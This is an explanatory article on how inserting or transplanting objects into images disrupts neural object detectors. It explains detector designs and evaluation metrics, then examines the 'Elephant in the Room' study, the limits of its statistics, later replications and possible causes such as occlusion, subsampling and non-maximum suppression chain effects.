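# How added objects and changed scenes disrupt object detectors, and which remedies help

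## How does an object detector work, and where does the rest of the scene come in?

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangular box, a category such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and robots use them to find objects to pick up. An object's context is everything else in the image (the other objects, the background, the layout).

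The box a detector draws around a chair depends partly on the rest of the scene. If someone pastes an elephant into a photograph of a living room, the detector may miss or relabel other objects whose own pixels have not changed. A change in the detector's output for an object that the altered pixels do not touch is called a non-local effect. It can only happen if information travels from one part of the image to another inside the detector, and each of the main detector designs carries that information in its own ways.

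### Boxes, overlap and accuracy

The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels coincide, their IoU is 1. If one is then moved 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so a shift of a fifth of the width lowers the IoU by a third, to about 0.67.

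Detectors tend to produce several slightly shifted boxes for the same object, and most remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the best remaining box. In the example, both boxes survive at a threshold of 0.7, but the lower-scoring one is deleted at 0.45. NMS is one way an object can affect the detection of another. It uses only boxes and scores, not image features, so if the boxes of two real objects overlap enough, it deletes the lower-scoring one as if it were a duplicate.

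IoU also underlies the standard accuracy score, average precision (AP), which Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, calls "frustratingly difficult" to understand and implement. To score one category, such as cats, an evaluator sorts all the cat detections from all the test images by confidence and goes down the list. A detection is a hit if its IoU with a real cat reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that cat. Otherwise it is a false alarm. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all real cats found so far.

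Suppose there are three cats, and the list runs hit, false alarm, hit, hit. Precision is 1 at the first cat, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) uses a simple version of AP, the mean of these three values, which is 0.81. Most papers print AP as a percentage, here 81. If the detector never finds the third cat, its precision there counts as zero and AP drops to 56. mAP is the mean of AP over all categories.

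Two collections of labelled photographs recur throughout this literature. PASCAL VOC covers 20 everyday categories, with about 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing in its 2007 edition. COCO covers 80 categories in 118,000 training and 5,000 validation images, with about seven objects per image. COCO's main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so imprecise boxes lower it. The shifted box above would pass at only four of the ten. All these scores are averages over thousands of unaltered photographs, so a detector can score very well and still be easily disrupted by something added to the picture.

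### Features and the receptive field

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, passes this grid through a stack of layers. In each layer, small filters, often 3 by 3 positions in size, slide across the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by learned weights and adds up the products. After a simple nonlinear step, the results form a new grid called a feature map. Some layers also subsample, keeping only about every second position, so the maps get smaller through the stack.

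Each number in a feature map depends only on a limited patch of the original image, called its receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters and no subsampling, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second, and 21 in the tenth. Subsampling makes it grow much faster because it multiplies the width, while an extra layer only adds to it.

Pixels inside a unit's receptive field can all affect its output, but not equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. Influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the unit along many more paths through the layers than pixels at the edge do. For a stack of n layers with k by k filters of equal weights, and no nonlinear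 steps, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 3 by 3 filters, going from ten layers to forty increases the standard deviation from 2.6 pixels to 5.2, while the width of the full receptive field grows from 21 pixels to 81. The region with most of the influence therefore takes up a smaller share of the receptive field as networks get deeper, although Luo and colleagues also found that training enlarges this region.

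Distant pixels can therefore affect the output, but usually only weakly. The derivative changes with the image, and the bell curve describes its behaviour over many images, so a particular distant object could still have a large effect.

### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

R-CNN, an early CNN detector, cropped each candidate region out of the image and ran the network on every crop separately, so pixels outside a crop could not affect its result. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) cite it in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* as a detector that did not use context. It was also slow, taking more than 40 seconds per image. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) introduced a version that ran the convolutional layers once over the whole image and shared the resulting feature map among all the candidates. This made detection 213 times faster, with higher accuracy. It also meant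 that the network combined information from neighbouring pixels before it processed any candidate region separately.

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, then moved the search for candidates into the network as well. Their detector works in two stages:

1. A CNN turns the image into a feature map. For an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels the map has about 60 by 40 positions, each 16 pixels from the next.
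2. A small "region proposal network" slides over the map. At each position it considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. It scores each for how likely it is to contain any object, and adjusts its edges. That makes some 20,000 candidates. NMS at an IoU of 0.7 thins out the overlapping ones, and the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage.
3. For each surviving proposal, a pooling step lays a fixed grid over the corresponding part of the feature map and keeps the largest value of every feature in each grid cell. Proposals of all sizes thus yield the same number of features.
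4. Further layers turn these features into category scores and a corrected box.

Context enters at the second step because the proposal network's receptive field can be larger than the box it scores. With the larger of the two CNNs that Ren and colleagues tried, the receptive field is 228 pixels wide, while the smallest square anchor is 128 pixels wide. The score of such a proposal therefore draws on a patch with more than three times the area of its box. Context also enters at the third step, where pooling crops the feature map, because features near the edge of the crop depend partly on pixels outside it.

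Researchers disagree somewhat about how much context this provides. Redmon and colleagues, whose rival detector is described next, argued that Fast R-CNN often mistakes background for objects because it lacks access to the larger scene. Saha and colleagues classed Faster R-CNN as using context implicitly, since it computes its features in one pass over the whole image. Both descriptions can be right, because a receptive field of about 200 pixels covers a chair's surroundings but not the far side of the room. In deeper networks, the receptive field grows until it covers the whole image.

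### One stage: YOLO

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) dropped the proposal stage. Its detector, YOLO, resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. An object belongs to the cell that contains its centre. In a single pass, the network outputs two boxes per cell, 98 in all, and one set of category probabilities per cell. Each box has a confidence that combines the probability of an object with the expected IoU. A box's final score for a category is its confidence multiplied by its cell's probability for that category. The first version ran at 45 images per second.

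Any pixel in the image can in principle affect any of those 98 boxes, because YOLO's 24 convolutional layers are followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every position of the feature map. Redmon and colleagues presented this as a strength because the network "implicitly encodes contextual information", and it made less than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN. Saha and colleagues point out that in the successor, YOLOv2, the receptive fields of the last layer still span the whole image.

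Nearby objects can also interfere with each other more directly. Each 64-pixel cell in YOLO's grid has only one set of category probabilities, so a cat and a cup whose centres fall in the same cell compete for it. YOLO had trouble with flocks of birds for this kind of reason. It still benefits from non-maximum suppression (NMS), which adds 2 to 3 points of mAP.

### Attention over the whole image: DETR

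*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third design, DETR. It starts with an ordinary CNN and passes the feature map to a transformer, a type of network first developed for translating text. The transformer uses a operation called attention. For each position on the map, it computes a weight for every other position according to how well their features match, then mixes in the features of all of them in proportion to those weights. An image of 800 by 1,333 pixels gives about 1,050 positions, and so over a million pairs in each attention step. Because two objects in opposite corners are connected as directly as two that touch, distance no longer matters much.

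This happens in the encoder, the first half of the transformer. The decoder, the second half, starts from a fixed set of 100 learned vectors called object queries. The queries exchange information with one another and gather features from the encoder's output. Each query then produces either one box with a category or "no object".

DETR needs no NMS because it learns to make only one prediction for each object. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction. It chooses the pairing with the best overall match, based on the predicted probability of the correct category and how closely the boxes agree. Training then pushes every unpaired prediction towards "no object", so a second box on the same cat counts as a mistake. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) describes the exchange between queries as an implicit, learned form of NMS. Carion and colleagues tested this by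 running standard NMS on the output of each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, where the queries cannot yet compare their results, and did slight harm after the last. One detection can therefore still suppress another in DETR, but this happens inside the network and is not limited by a fixed rule about overlap.

When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, which applies attention across the whole image, AP on COCO fell from 40.6 to 36.7, with the largest loss on large objects. They suggest that the encoder helps by "disentangling objects", and their attention maps seem to show it separating one animal from the next. The mechanism that connects every object with every other, and so raises concern about non-local effects, may therefore also help keep objects apart. But the evidence is an accuracy figure on ordinary photographs and a handful of attention maps, so it doesn't show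 what the same connections do in an altered scene.

Researchers are still developing models based on DETR. According to *Where, How, and When* (2026), Deformable DETR restricts attention to a few learned locations. *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) replaces the pairing algorithm with a learned one.

### What designers hoped to gain from context

For years, designers worked to make detectors use more context. Gupta, Hariharan and Malik (2015), in *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection*, give the example of a baseball bat that is nearly invisible against its background. The batter is easy to find, and his pose shows where the bat must be. Similarly, a computer mouse is a small dark blob, but the keyboard beside it and the monitor above it help identify it. Blur, like small size, makes an object harder to recognize without context. Borji reproduces a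 well-known demonstration in which people see a smudge as a car in one street scene and see the same smudge, rotated 90 degrees, as a pedestrian in another.

Adding scene context produced modest gains. Gupta and colleagues gave Fast R-CNN extra features from up to 16 other regions of the image, which raised mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.5 from 41.9 to 42.8, and from 14.0 to 15.7 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A second model, which predicted the position of sports gear and accessories from the people in the image, raised AP for baseball bats from 21.4 to 27.7, but the average over such items rose by less than 5% in relative terms. Detection of vehicles and furniture got slightly worse with the extra scene features.

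Barnea and Ben-Shahar found the same pattern in twelve earlier papers, including the 2009 *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* by Divvala and colleagues. A few categories gained a lot, but most methods added less than 2 points of AP in most categories. To estimate the largest possible gain, Barnea and Ben-Shahar took Faster R-CNN's detections on COCO, assumed perfect knowledge of which other objects were in the image and where, and computed a near-optimal way to rescore each detection using one or two of these clues. Suitcases could gain 5.5 points, with another suitcase as the best clue, while cats could gain only 1.6. Most of the possible gain vanished when they required an IoU of 0.75. A badly placed box around a cat has the same surroundings as a good one, so context raises the scores of both.

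An experiment by Borji suggests why the gains are so small. He trained image classifiers to name COCO objects from crops. They were right 86.7% of the time from the object alone, 69.7% from the surroundings alone (out to twice the size of the box), and at best 87.7% from both together. Context is very informative, but it mostly repeats what the object's own pixels already provide.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar, and Gupta and colleagues, measured how much additional context helps detectors whose features had already absorbed some of it. Their results don't quite support the conclusion that detectors could give up context with almost no loss in performance. Neither study measured how much performance a detector would lose without any context, and for small objects that loss is probably larger than the gains they measured.

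### Two kinds of remedy

Context can harm detection when features from outside an object change how the detector handles it, a problem called feature interference. Designers can address it with two kinds of remedy. An architectural remedy changes how the network passes or separates information from different regions of the image. A targeted remedy keeps the architecture and counters a known failure by changing the training data, adding a term to the training loss, filtering the input, or checking the output.

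Saha and colleagues tried both architectural and targeted remedies on YOLOv2. For the architectural one, they shrank the filters in the later layers to a single position, so that those layers no longer mix neighbouring positions. They did not expect it to help much, since smaller filters reduce the network's capacity and a fixed receptive field that suits a bottle is too small for a bus. For the targeted ones, they kept the network and either added a penalty during training whenever features outside a box influenced its score, or pasted out-of-place objects into the training images. Like the smaller filters, the penalty is meant to make the detector rely on what is inside the box. It counts as targeted because it leaves the connections to the rest of the scene in place and only discourages their use through training.

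## What happens when an extra object is pasted into a scene?

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on the result. They repeated the test with the elephant at different positions across the room. The detector often missed the elephant, although it was always in plain view. It also stopped detecting some of the other objects in the room or changed their labels, even when the elephant did not touch them.

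This result is about detectors available in 2018. Researchers still cite it as the demonstration that an out-of-place object can disrupt the detection of nearby objects, although the paper consists largely of pictures and its only statistics come from 29 images.

### Cutting, pasting and sliding

COCO's labels include a mask for each object, which marks exactly the pixels that belong to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied only the elephant's pixels into the new scene, so everything outside its outline stayed unchanged. They called this method "object transplanting".

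They conceded that an elephant in a living room may seem contrived, so they also built test scenes at random. They drew two images from COCO's validation set, picked a random object in one and pasted it into the other. They excluded objects so large that there was little room to move them, and objects so small that only their original surroundings made them recognizable. They then moved the object across and down the scene in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it fully inside the frame. A 200-by-200-pixel object has 45 × 29 = 1,305 possible positions in a 640-by-480-pixel image, so one pair of photographs yields about a thousand test images.

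The pasted object was a large, obvious change to the image. Simply trying it in one position after another produced many mistakes, even though nobody tuned the images to cause them. Adversarial examples, a well-known way to fool neural networks, instead depend on a search for small pixel changes that make the network fail.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used five detectors already trained on COCO, from a public collection called the TensorFlow Object Detection API. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN, with mAP scores of 37 and 43. Two were versions of Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline objects as well as box them, and they scored 33 and 36. The fifth was SSD, a fast one-stage detector like YOLO, which scored 21. Most of the examples they discuss come from the Faster R-CNN model that scored 43. It took 1.83 seconds per image, against 0.6 for the runner-up, but they chose it because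 it was probably one of the strongest detectors of the day. The weaker detectors made similar errors.

### Flickering, renaming and effects at a distance

The paper shows the living room with the elephant in eleven positions. The detector did not detect the elephant in five of them and labeled it a chair in one. When it found the elephant, its confidence could change sharply between positions. The elephant's pixels were the same in every picture, so these changes must come from its position and surroundings.

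Detections of other objects also changed. The detector no longer found the cup in two of the eleven pictures and a book in five, and in one picture it labeled the chair a couch. It had not detected the elephant in that picture, so the elephant's pixels could change the output for the chair even when the elephant itself went undetected. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that feature interference caused most of what they saw.

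The random scenes gave similar results. For each position of the pasted object, Rosenfeld and colleagues counted the categories that the detector reported confidently but had not reported in the original photograph. They then ranked the images by this count, so the published scenes are probably worse than typical.

In one example, a keyboard was pasted among hot dogs on a table. In the original photograph, the strongest detector had found the table and a couple of hot dogs. With the keyboard added, it found the keyboard with high confidence, but it labelled one hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut, and labelled what was left of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in other positions, it mistook the area below the table for a couch, the sign's holder for a chair and another hot dog for a teddy bear. When a bear was pasted into a different scene, the same detector reported a kite,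 a knife and a cellphone, each with the bear in a different position.

Partial hiding explains some of these errors. The keyboard covered part of the first hot dog and part of the sign, and detectors were known to have trouble with partly hidden objects. The hot-dog scene is therefore weaker evidence of non-local effects than the living room, where the elephant did not overlap some of the objects whose detections changed.

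### Duplicates and a misread sign

Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that a network can be expected to cope with an elephant beside a bookshelf even if it has never seen the two together, because no training set can contain every pair of categories and people manage without one. They also tried the opposite extreme and copied an object to another place *in the same image*. The copy adds no new category to the scene and comes from the same camera and the same light.

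They did this with four randomly picked images and the strongest detector, and errors still appeared. The detector labelled the foot of a copied cow as a "remote" when it was near a television, and the lower part of a plant, partly hidden and close to a person's hand, as a handbag or a cup. The detector can therefore go wrong even without an unfamiliar combination of categories. The wrong labels also fit their surroundings rather well, since remote controls do lie near televisions and people do hold cups. However, these examples mostly concern the copied or half-hidden objects themselves, so they provide little evidence about objects that the copy did not touch.

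Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a couple of pictures on the website of Google's Vision API, a commercial image-analysis service that can read text. In one picture, they placed a keyboard in two different positions, both far from a sign. The service read the sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one position and "La Cop" with it in the other. This suggests that non-local effects also occur outside object detection, but the evidence is anecdotal, the service's workings are not public, and Rosenfeld and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

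### Measuring how much the detections changed

To estimate how common the effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved a transplanted object through each of them in steps of 5 pixels, half the earlier step. The 200-pixel object from the example above would have 5,073 positions. At each one, they compared the detector's output with its output on the original photograph and computed a match score, S:

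1. Link every box in the new output with every box in the old output that has the same category. The weight of each link is the IoU of the two boxes.
2. Choose the pairing with the largest total IoU in which no box has more than one partner.
3. Divide that total by the number of old detections, or by the number of new detections minus one, whichever is larger.

The formula is S = (sum of the IoUs of matched boxes) / max(N_new − 1, N_old). Subtracting 1 from N_new keeps the detection of the transplanted object from lowering S. If nothing else has changed, S is 1.

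Suppose the detector finds a person, a couch and a cup in the original photograph. After an elephant is pasted in, the detector finds the elephant, the person with the same box (IoU 1.0) and the couch with a slightly different box (IoU 0.9), but not the cup. Excluding the elephant, there are three detections before the paste and two after it. The sum of the IoUs is divided by the larger count, so S = (1.0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63. A position counts as "affected" if S is below a chosen threshold, so this one is affected at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

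The score S depends on how crowded the scene is. If the detector loses the only object in a picture, S falls from 1 to 0, but if it loses one of ten and the other nine are unchanged, S falls only to 0.9. S also compares the detector's output after the paste with its original output, not with the correct labels. If the paste removed a false detection, S would fall even though the output had improved.

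The table gives the percentage of positions that counted as affected in the 29 images at each threshold.

| Positions and matching rule | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, boxes may match across categories | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| At most 20% of any original object covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
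| No original object covered | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

The top row includes sensible behaviour as well as faults. A detector is right not to report a cup that the elephant hides completely, and if the elephant hides half the couch, a smaller box around the visible half is reasonable, but both responses lower S.

The bottom row is the relevant one for non-local effects, because there the transplanted object's box did not overlap any of the original boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, only 4.5% of these positions were affected. Presumably this percentage excludes positions with overlap, since Rosenfeld and colleagues write that they discarded them. Most of the 20.6% in the top row therefore seems to come from objects that the transplanted object partly or wholly covered.

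Letting boxes match across categories lowers the top row from 20.6% to 15.9% at the same threshold. So in most affected positions, boxes had disappeared, moved or appeared, and a changed category label alone could not explain the low score.

The high figures at 0.99 mostly reflect small shifts in the boxes, at least where the transplanted object covered nothing. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the old box is 9,900/10,100 = 0.98. If every box in the scene moved that far, S would be 0.98 and the position would count as affected, although no user would notice the difference.

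In the bottom row, 9.0% of positions score below 0.95 and 22.4% score below 0.99. S therefore lies between those two values at 13.4% of positions, about 60% of those below 0.99. A lost object is unlikely to explain these scores, because even if all the other boxes stay exactly where they were, losing one object leaves S at 0.95 or higher only in a scene with at least 20 detections. These tiny shifts are literally non-local effects, and they fit the weak influence of distant pixels that Luo and colleagues measured, but they aren't failures. The 75.6% is therefore not the share of positions where the detector broke down.

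### How much weight the numbers can bear

The table doesn't measure the first two findings, because S doesn't depend on whether the detector finds a transplanted elephant, misses it or calls it a chair. The paper doesn't report how often a transplanted object goes undetected or gets the wrong name, so the evidence for those findings is the pictures.

Errors can also leave S unchanged. If the detector misses the elephant, finds the person, the couch and the cup exactly as before, and adds a false detection of a dog, there are four detections. Subtracting one to allow for the elephant leaves three, so S = 3/3 = 1. One false detection goes uncounted in this way whenever the detector misses the transplanted object, as it did in five of the eleven living-room pictures.

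A position can also count as affected when detection of the original object hasn't changed. If a photograph contains one object, which the detector still finds perfectly, but the detector puts two boxes on the pasted elephant, one labelled "elephant" and one "sheep", then S = 1/2. That position counts as affected at the 0.7 threshold. Some positions in the bottom row may be of this kind, but the published numbers don't show how many, so it is hard to tell whether 4.5% is too high or too low.

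A more basic uncertainty is what the threshold refers to, because Rosenfeld and colleagues define it in two ways. In the text, as above, a position is affected if S falls below the threshold. In the caption of their table, the threshold is the smallest IoU at which two boxes of the same category count as a match, and a position is affected if the detection of *any* original object has changed. In the example of the lost cup, the position is affected only at thresholds above 0.63 under the rule in the text, but at every threshold under the rule in the caption, because the cup has no match.

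The rule in the text is more detailed than the one in the caption, so the 4.5% is probably based on the text's rule. If so, it leaves out positions where the detector lost one untouched object in a scene with several others, and the share of positions where it lost at least one untouched object could be higher. If the 4.5% is based on the caption's rule, it already includes those losses.

The sample is also small, at 29 images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues don't explain how they chose them or name the detector behind the table. Each image was tested with the elephant at thousands of positions, but two pictures in which it has moved by 5 pixels are nearly the same, so the number of independent tests is much closer to 29. If each image counts equally in the average, a single photograph in which the detector failed at every uncovered position would contribute 100/29 = 3.4 percentage points.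 The 4.5% could therefore come largely from one or two scenes, and readers can't check this without a figure for the spread between images.

The table groups all the "no object covered" cases together, whether the transplanted object was one pixel from its neighbour's box or on the other side of the room. Only the pictures show that the effect can reach across a room.

### Pasted edges and the missing human baseline

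As Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, a cut-out elephant has an abrupt edge where its outline meets the new background. Real photographs may not contain edges like that. The elephant may also float in mid-air or be the wrong size for the room. The researchers ran no control with a plain grey shape of the same size, or with smoothed edges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an elephant from the effect of an odd-looking patch.

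The same problem affects later work with pasted objects. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pasted hands and forearms into pictures of litter. They note that such a composite "adds pixels, texture, boundaries, and occlusion at the same time", so they do not attribute any difference to the meaning of the context alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues also pasted copies of objects into the same image they came from, which removes the unfamiliar pairing of categories but not the cut edges.

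The detector's output for the chair changed even though the chair's own pixels did not, so the non-local effect is real whether an elephant or an unnatural edge caused it. However, the edges make it uncertain whether a real elephant in a real living room would have the same effect.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compare detectors unfavourably with people, but they tested no people. They say only that humans can recognize objects out of context, though it takes them longer. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) cites many behavioural studies in which people, too, detected objects more slowly and less accurately in an unusual scene than against a familiar background.

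*When Pigs Fly* (2021) compared people and models on the same pictures, including 2,259 cut-and-paste images with objects from 55 categories. The images varied in the size of the object and in whether its surroundings were normal, minimal, fitting or unfitting. The researchers warned that a completely fair comparison is "close to impossible", because people have decades of visual experience.

Both papers are about recognizing the out-of-place object, which corresponds to the elephant. Neither addresses whether people who see an elephant in a living room become worse at finding the cup. That seems very unlikely if they have time to look around, but it is less clear for a brief glimpse. Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment includes no human figure to compare with the 4.5%.

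### From the paper to the press

Quanta Magazine covered the study in September 2018 in an article titled *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. Rosenfeld told Quanta that the results showed "how brittle current object detection systems are". Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in the work, called it "clever and important" and a reminder that deep learning "isn't really that deep". Tsotsos suggested that people do better because they can take a second look when a scene confuses them.

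Parts of the article go beyond what the experiment tested. It opens by saying that AI systems failed a vision test "a child could accomplish with ease", but nobody had given the test to a child or an adult. It also warns that a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian because it had passed a turkey a second earlier. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran their detectors on still images, one at a time, so their results don't show whether an object can affect detections after it has left the picture. They do suggest a danger when a turkey and a pedestrian are in the same frame. The article also gives no frequencies, so a reader could easily think that the elephant disrupted detection nearly everywhere.

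Researchers have sometimes stated the result strongly as well. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) uses the elephant picture as its example and cites the study for the claim that out-of-context objects can "severely affect" the detection of the other objects in an image. The pictures show that this can happen, but the figure of 4.5% of positions does not fit well with the idea that it usually does.

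### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one seems to have published a study that repeats the experiment on current detectors by pasting an extra object into a scene, sliding it across, and measuring how this affects detection of the objects it does not touch.

The closest thing to a replication is *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, which software-testing researchers presented in 2020. Their tool, MetaOD, inserts an extra object into a photograph and checks whether the detections of everything else stay the same. It needs no human labels because it uses the detector's output on the original photograph as the standard. MetaOD also excludes detections of the inserted object before comparing the outputs, which is cleaner than subtracting one from the count. It is designed to produce natural-looking images, so the results should depend less on crude pasting.

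MetaOD found tens of thousands of errors in four commercial detection services and four pretrained TensorFlow models. This is good evidence that the problem was not limited to Rosenfeld and colleagues' 29 images. The total shows that errors are easy to produce, but it isn't a rate and can't be compared with the 4.5%. These detectors are also about as old as the ones in the original study. *ObjTest*, a similar tool that can also remove or replace objects, tests three sizes of the somewhat newer YOLOv5.

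Research on more recent detectors supports the first of the 2018 findings, that a detector may find or miss an added object depending on where it is. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested models that search for whatever a text prompt describes, including Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. They used an image generator to add objects to street photographs instead of pasting in cut-outs. For each selected scene, they made 2,000 pictures, each with an object at a random place on the road, and mapped where Grounding DINO missed it.

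The misses clustered in some parts of the road, where the detector overlooked most objects, while in other parts it found every one. Clusters also appeared when every object was a "robot", so differences between kinds of object can't fully explain them. Mütze and colleagues concluded that an object's location mattered more than what it was, although the difficult areas varied between scenes, models and prompts.

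This test is less exact than sliding one elephant across a room. The generator produced a new robot each time, so the object's appearance changed along with its position, and some robots may have been harder to recognize. But a generated object blends into its surroundings better than a cut-out, so hard edges are a less likely cause. Mütze and colleagues measured only whether the detector found the added object, not whether adding it changed how the detector handled other objects in the street.

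Other recent tests have the same gap. *ORIC* (2025) tests two open-vocabulary detectors and 18 models that answer questions about images, and reports failures even among models that do very well on standard tests. In one example, GPT-5 recognized a computer mouse in an office but missed a train. Like the missed elephant, this is a failure to recognize the odd object rather than an effect of that object on its neighbours. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) did test current detectors on systematically altered scenes, but it transformed an existing object or replaced the background, and never added an extra object.

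## Why does one object change how another is detected?

Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss six possible reasons why a pasted elephant might change the detection of a chair:

- The elephant may hide part of an object.
- Its cut edges may look unlike anything in the training images.
- Subsampling may make the network sensitive to small shifts.
- The detector may have learned which objects usually occur together.
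- Non-maximum suppression may pass a change from box to box.
- Features from the elephant may mix with those of the chair.

They think the last of these, feature interference, is "perhaps the root cause" of most of what they saw.

Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, an unnatural edge can affect the detection of a chair far from it in the image only if something in the detector spreads the edge's effect. A full explanation therefore needs to identify both the source of the disturbance and how it spreads.

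### Hidden parts and cut edges

An object can change how another is detected by partly covering it (partial occlusion). If the elephant hides half of a cup, the detector can use only the visible half. In the transplant experiment, the effects became much rarer when the elephant covered nothing, but they did not stop. Occlusion therefore probably explains most of the large changes but not the non-local ones.

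Cut edges could cause non-local effects. Two controls missing from the transplant experiment could test this, a plain grey shape and an elephant with blended edges. If the grey shape disrupted detection as much as the original elephant and the blended elephant disrupted it very little, the edges would be the cause. An equally strong effect from the blended elephant would rule them out.

### Subsampling and small shifts

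A convolutional network can respond differently to an object when it moves, although many people expect otherwise because the same filters slide over the whole image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) explains how subsampling causes this. For example, a filter might respond only when a cat's ear is exactly at its centre, and the next layer might keep only the even positions. The response gets through when the ear is at position 4, but if the ear moves one pixel to position 5, the layer drops the response and later layers receive nothing.

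A filter that also responded when the ear was slightly off-centre would avoid this problem. Subsampling is safe if the layer samples the map at least twice per cycle of its fastest variation. Azulay and Weiss found that modern networks violate this condition, especially in their deeper layers. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they studied, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 60² = 3,600 possible shifts.

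They measured the effect on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. When they moved the crop by one pixel diagonally, three common networks changed their top answer for 6 to 7% of the images. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the same networks changed their answer for 18 to 20%. The highest rate they found was close to 30%. Training on shifted copies of the images didn't prevent this, because the networks learned to ignore shifts only in pictures much like the ones they had trained on, and a living room with an elephant in it is unlike those pictures. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that more recent networks also struggle with small, realistic changes to an image.

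Azulay and Weiss tested classifiers, which give one answer for the whole image, but detectors use similar convolutional layers. Subsampling could therefore help explain why the elephant is detected at some positions and missed at others. The chair doesn't move, so subsampling alone can't explain the changes in how it is detected. At most it contributes indirectly, because the elephant produces different features at each position, and their effect on the chair's detection also differs.

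In the Faster R-CNN example, neighbouring positions on the feature map are 16 pixels apart. If this explanation is right, moving the elephant by exactly 16 pixels on a plain background should leave its detection almost unchanged, while moving it by 8 pixels may change it noticeably. The test is less conclusive in a real room, because the pixels around the elephant change too.

### Learned associations

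A detector trained on photographs of offices and living rooms can learn that remote controls lie near televisions. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that detectors of the time rarely modelled such relations between categories explicitly, but seemed to learn some of them anyway. For example, one detector reported a person near a pasted keyboard.

Borji's crop experiment shows how strongly a network can come to depend on an object's surroundings. He trained a classifier on crops twice the size of each COCO object, and it identified 87.3% of objects correctly in crops of that size but only 63.0% in crops of the object alone. A second classifier, trained on the tight crops, did almost as well on them as the first did on the larger ones, so the object's own pixels were enough to identify most objects. Part of the first classifier's drop in accuracy may come from a change in scale, because an object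 fills more of the picture once its surroundings are gone.

To test whether an association causes a particular error, an experimenter could replace the neighbouring object with a different one of the same size and brightness. If a detector labels a cow's foot "remote" because it is near a television, the label should change when a painting replaces the television. If the label stays the same, something other than the neighbour's identity must explain the error.

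### A chain reaction in non-maximum suppression

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) could also make an untouched object disappear, even if its features don't change. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the elephant could hide part of object A, so that A no longer suppresses an overlapping box B. B might then affect another box, and so on.

Suppose a detector produces three 100-by-100-pixel boxes in a row, A, B and C, with left edges at 0, 30 and 60 pixels. A and B have an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54, as do B and C, but A and C have an IoU of only 40/160 = 0.25. NMS deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box that was kept is above 0.5.

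1. In the original photograph, A scores 0.9, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.7. NMS keeps A and deletes B. C survives, because it hardly overlaps A and B is already gone. The output is A and C.
2. Someone pastes in an elephant that covers the leftmost 30 pixels of A. It doesn't touch B or C. A's score drops to 0.2.
3. B now has the highest score, so NMS keeps it and deletes both A and C. The output is B alone.

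C has disappeared, although its pixels, features and score have not changed. A fourth box D, 30 pixels further along, would reappear because C no longer suppresses it.

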